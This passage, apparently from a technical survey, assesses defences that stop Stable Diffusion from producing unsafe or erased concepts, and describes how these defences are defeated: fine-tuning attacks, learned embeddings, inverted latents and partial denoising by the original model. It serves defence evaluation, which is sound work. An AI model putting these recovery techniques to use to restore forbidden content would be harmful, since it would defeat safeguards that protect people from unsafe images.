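*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 to spoil unsafe images. It trains the decoder to output a nearly blank picture when the latent represents unsafe content. It also trains the U-Net to estimate zero noise in unsafe images, which leaves nothing to subtract, so denoising fails. It then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes each part, and adjusts the weights until the output stays spoiled after that fine-tuning.

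The Patronus study fine-tuned the U-Nets of Patronus, ESD and SafeGen on the same 200 captioned unsafe images and tracked the CLIP score on unsafe prompts (here the cosine similarity times 100). ESD's score reached 32.5 almost at once, and SafeGen's soon reached 34.2. Patronus stayed at about 17.5 throughout, and its sample images remained corrupted. Completely black pictures scored between 15.1 and 15.7 on the study's three sets of unsafe prompts, so a model that could no longer draw anything would score about as low as Patronus did.

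Li, Pang and colleagues also use the training loss as evidence. In separate attacks on the decoder, the most successful run reached a loss of 0.019 on unsafe images, compared with about 0.003 for the original decoder. They conclude that the decoder still couldn't produce usable unsafe pictures. The loss is a mean squared error, so the typical error per pixel was $\sqrt{0.019/0.003}\approx 2.5$ times the original's. An error of that size could mean unusable noise or a recognisable picture with blurring or the wrong colours. The loss was also still falling, from 0.032 at step 40 to 0.019 at step 50, where the published table ends. In attacks on the U-Net, the best runs ended only slightly above the original model's loss, so the loss is even weaker evidence there.

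Patronus does little harm to ordinary images before anyone attacks it. On everyday captions, its FID was 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the original model, and the defence wrongly reacted to only 1% of harmless prompts. These checks were run before the malicious fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the model could still draw a bicycle afterwards.

Running unrelated prompts at every checkpoint, on both the defended and the undefended model, can reveal general damage. Suppose that after fine-tuning on golf balls, the undefended model draws golf balls in 80% of images and bicycles in 90%, while the defended model draws them in 10% and 15%. The defended model draws bicycles a sixth as often as the undefended model. If damage had reduced golf balls in the same proportion, they would appear in about 13% of images, so general damage could explain nearly all of the gap between 80% and 10%. If the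 defended model still drew bicycles in 88% of images, general damage could explain almost none of the gap.

Image quality should be measured separately, because a detector may recognise a bicycle in a badly distorted picture. A good FID estimate takes thousands of images, so it is more practical to compute FID only at the first and last checkpoints. At each checkpoint, people or a vision-language judge can count the images that show nothing recognisable.

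Developers of such defences can reasonably reply that they intend malicious training to damage the model, since someone who trains it on forbidden images has no claim to a working model afterwards. Li, Pang and colleagues treat corrupted output after such training as a success, and meta-unlearning has a similar aim.

This reply is convincing for deliberate misuse, but the developer must also show that harmless fine-tuning doesn't trigger the damage and that the damage lasts. The first requires fine-tuning the model on harmless data and repeating the same quality checks. For the second, a tester can train the spoiled model further on ordinary pictures without golf balls. If golf balls come back along with bicycles and everything else, the damage had only hidden the concept.

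### The fine-tuning may have been too weak

Li, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can stop someone with unlimited data and computing power, because that person could train a new model from scratch. They therefore aim to increase the data and computation an attack needs. In their stress test, Patronus began to produce occasional unsafe images once the attack exceeded 2,000 training examples and 500 steps. They describe this as 10 times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat existing defences. However, they compare Patronus with ESD and SafeGen, which weren't designed to withstand fine-tuning. A comparison with IMMA or ResAlign would be more informative.

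A long test can still be too easy if it closely resembles the fine-tuning that the defence simulated. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in four immunisation methods. IMMA and its multi-concept version, MIMA, apply to image generators, CondNum applies to image classifiers, and CLAMP, which aims to hold up over long fine-tuning, applies to both. The researchers kept the target the same and changed one part of the fine-tuning at a time: the training data, the training settings or the form of the starting weights.

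For image generators, they tried to restore artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured protection with the similarity gap ratio from the IMMA experiments. This is the percentage by which immunisation lowers the fine-tuned model's similarity to the target style. A ratio of zero means the immunised model relearns the style as well as the same model without immunisation. The table shows the published results averaged over artists, or over groups of artists for MIMA.

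| Defence | Fine-tuning as simulated | Different data | Different settings | Different form of starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | 8.2 | −5.3 | Not reported |

The data changed in several ways at once for IMMA and CLAMP, but only in the captions for MIMA. In every case, protection fell by nearly half or more.

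The ratio could also fall because the comparison model got worse at learning the style, which wouldn't count against the defence. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore report both models separately. With different settings, the similarity reached by the models without immunisation fell by only 0.009 on average. For the immunised models, it rose by 0.100 with IMMA and 0.127 with CLAMP, so the defence had lost much of its effect.

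How much protection remains is less certain. For one artist, IMMA's ratio dropped to −1.5 with different data, which the researchers interpret as immunisation making the model more vulnerable. But the standard deviation over seeds was 1.6, so the result is compatible with no difference. MIMA's negative ratios are more convincing because they appeared in all four groups of artists. By contrast, CLAMP's ratio for one artist was still 24 under different settings, down from 37. The results support the claim in the paper's title that immunisation isn't reliable, but they don't show that it never helps.

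Li, Wang and colleagues explain the loss of protection as overfitting to the simulated attacker, but their attempts to repair the defences suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When they immunised with IMMA using a wider range of captions, the ratio against unseen captions was 8.8, compared with 9.1 before the repair. They then immunised against one of the changed training settings and attacked with the same setting, which should have restored the protection if mismatch were the whole problem. Instead, the ratio was 6.0 for IMMA, compared with 6.8 without the repair, and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 20.6. The changed setting may make fine-tuning stronger, or the defences may need retuning to work with it, since the repair changed little else.

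Developers had partly answered this kind of criticism before it appeared. Zheng and Yeh had shown that IMMA's protection carries over between DreamBooth and textual inversion, and newer defences simulate a range of attacks. Patronus samples its simulated training settings from a list, and in its developers' tests it also withstood some settings not on that list. ResAlign's ablation remains the best evidence that varying the simulated attacks helps. The critique includes no tests of Patronus or ResAlign, so it leaves open how far varied simulation solves the problem.

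The classifier results in the same study come from a different task, in which the attacker freezes the immunised network and trains a simple classifier on its output to recognise, for example, car models or kinds of flower. Changing the training settings lowered CondNum's ratio from 35.6 to 10.1 on a set of vehicle photographs and from 5.6 to 0.9 on flowers. These results show that the weakness isn't limited to image generators, but they don't measure how often an erased object reappears in generated pictures.

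For a recovery test, the lesson is to change the data, the settings and the starting weights separately, then together, and to apply every change to the undefended model as well. The defence is only as strong as its worst result. If $A$ is the set of fine-tuning runs the tester chose in advance and $r_D(a)$ is the detection rate of the defended model after run $a$, the figure to report is

$$\max_{a\in A} r_D(a).$$

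The highest of several noisy measured rates tends to overestimate the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% after each of ten fine-tuning runs, and the tester generates 200 images per run. The standard error is 2.1 points, so the highest of the ten measured rates will on average be roughly 13%, about 1.5 standard errors too high. The tester should therefore generate new images from the model with the highest rate and report the rate in those.

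### The concept may be reachable without its name

Even after strong fine-tuning, a test that prompts only with "golf ball" may miss a model that draws golf balls in response to other inputs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of input: text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. A learned embedding is the word vector that textual inversion produces. An inverted latent replaces the random noise from which generation normally starts. Running the denoising process backwards from a finished picture produces this latent, which should lead back to the same picture.

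The experiment erased the ten everyday classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, such as airplanes, cats and ships, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The object detector GroundingDINO then counted how many images showed the erased class, with 150 images per class for ordinary prompts. On those prompts, it detected the class in 96.1% of the original model's images. The table gives the rates for the models after erasure.

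| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
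| Latent inverted with the erased model, prompt names the class | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |

Receler is trained against adversarial prompts, and such prompts did not raise the rate here. An embedding learned on the Receler model raised it to 56%, while one learned on the original model left it at 12.4%. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a tester needs to learn a new embedding for each checkpoint instead of reusing one throughout a recovery test.

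The results for inverted latents are harder to interpret. All three methods score between 92.9% and 94.9% with an empty prompt, even though their scores on embeddings differ greatly, possibly because the latent already contains most of the picture. Weng and colleagues note that the latent preserves information about the concept. Inversion is meant to let a model reproduce a given image, so even a model that had never learned about airplanes might reproduce one from such a latent.

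A comparison with the never-learned model from the golf-ball protocol would show whether inversion recovers the airplane from the erased model or copies it from the photographs. An easier control is to invert photographs of a newly designed toy, which the model can't have seen in training. If the erased model reproduces the toy as readily as the airplane, the test measures copying. If it reproduces the airplane much more often, it retains some information about airplanes.

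Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly disrupt the link between text and image. The embedding results support this for ESD and UCE, and Pham and colleagues' control with a missing digit gives some reason to trust those results. When ESD was tested with inverted latents, naming the erased class lowered the rate from 92.9% to 57.5%. This fits how ESD works, since it trains the model to steer images away from the concept when the prompt names it, and much of that effect is missing without the name.

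None of these experiments fine-tuned the erased model's weights. In a recovery test, the same inputs would show whether a defence that passes on ordinary prompts has stopped the concept from returning or only stopped the concept's name from producing it. As with paraphrases, the tester should use these inputs both before and after fine-tuning.

A defence can also lower these scores without changing the model. Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, which finds the region of the latent that corresponds to the erased class and replaces it with random noise partway through generation. With inverted latents and an empty prompt, it reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Like Modular LoRA, IRECE suits a company that keeps its weights private, because anyone with the weights could leave it out. A low score with IRECE switched on is not evidence that the concept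 is gone from the weights.

### The concept may remain inside the network

A model that fails to draw golf balls from any input the tester tries may still be able to draw them with a little help. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) measure how much help an erased image generator needs. The original model does the first part of the denoising, and the erased model completes the image from the partly denoised latent, using the same prompt. The original model's share of the steps is $\psi$. With 50 steps and $\psi=0.25$, the original model does the first 12 steps and the erased model does the other 38.

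At $\psi=0.25$, a model with Van Gogh's style erased by ESD-x again produced that style for the prompt "Starry Night by Van Gogh". Another model produced dragons in the style that concept ablation was meant to remove. In an example with nudity erased by SDD, the images still contained no nudity. These are single examples with different targets, so they don't show that SDD is better in general.

Sen Sharma and colleagues use two scores to test this idea and track both as the original model's share of the generation grows. The Concept Retrieval Score measures how similar the erased model's latent representations are to the original model's. The Concept Confidence Score measures the probability that the finished images belong with the original model's images of the concept. For reference, they generate one set of images entirely with the original model and another entirely with the erased model.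 They interpret a return of the concept as concealment, their term for suppression without removal.

The tester also gives the erased model information about the concept by starting it from a half-finished latent. After 12 steps, the original model may have settled the layout and main colours of a Van Gogh, and the erased model may only be filling in the rest. Lu and colleagues' similar test of STEREO has the same weakness. Giving the same latents to a model that never learned the concept would show how much of the result comes from the latents alone.

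The test is more informative when repeated during fine-tuning. For each checkpoint, a tester could find the smallest $\psi$ at which golf balls appear in half the images. If this threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1, even while the rate on ordinary prompts stays at zero, the model is getting closer to generating golf balls. The latents from the original model are the same at every checkpoint, so the information in them can't explain the fall. Fine-tuning on other round objects could still cause a similar fall, so the undefended and never-learned models need the same measurement.

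A tester can also inspect the weights directly. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly immunising image generators had changed the cross-attention layers' response to artists' names. The change was 58 to 111 times stronger for the protected artist's name, and 11 to 15 times stronger for other artists' names, than for a random direction. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on the name, as it does for ESD and UCE in the embedding tests. This measures only the defence, so it doesn't show how much of the style remains elsewhere in the network.

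The study's measurements of internal features concern classifiers. CondNum packs a network's features (the numbers it computes from an image) into fewer directions, so that a simple classifier trained on them learns slowly. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the features effectively use. If $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the features along direction $i$, measured as a sum of squares, it is

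$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Two equally strong directions give a ratio of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives $1/(0.81+0.01)\approx1.22$.

On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, CondNum lowered the ratio from 2.26 to 1.39. Averaged over five points during training, a simple classifier was right 71.2% of the time with the altered features and 75.2% with the original ones. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy was about the same, at 78.7% with the altered features and 78.1% with the original ones. CondNum had clearly changed the network's features, but this slowed learning only a little and did not remove the information needed to tell the flowers apart.

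A tester could train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier on frozen features, to separate golf balls from ping-pong balls using an erased U-Net's features. Success would show that the features distinguish the two, but not that the model had kept anything from its training on golf balls. The flower network, for example, had learned from ImageNet rather than this flower dataset, yet general features such as colour and texture were enough to separate most of the 102 kinds. The probe's result therefore needs to be compared with that of the same probe on a model that never learned golf balls. Only a clearly better result on the erased model would indicate that it had kept something from its training on them.
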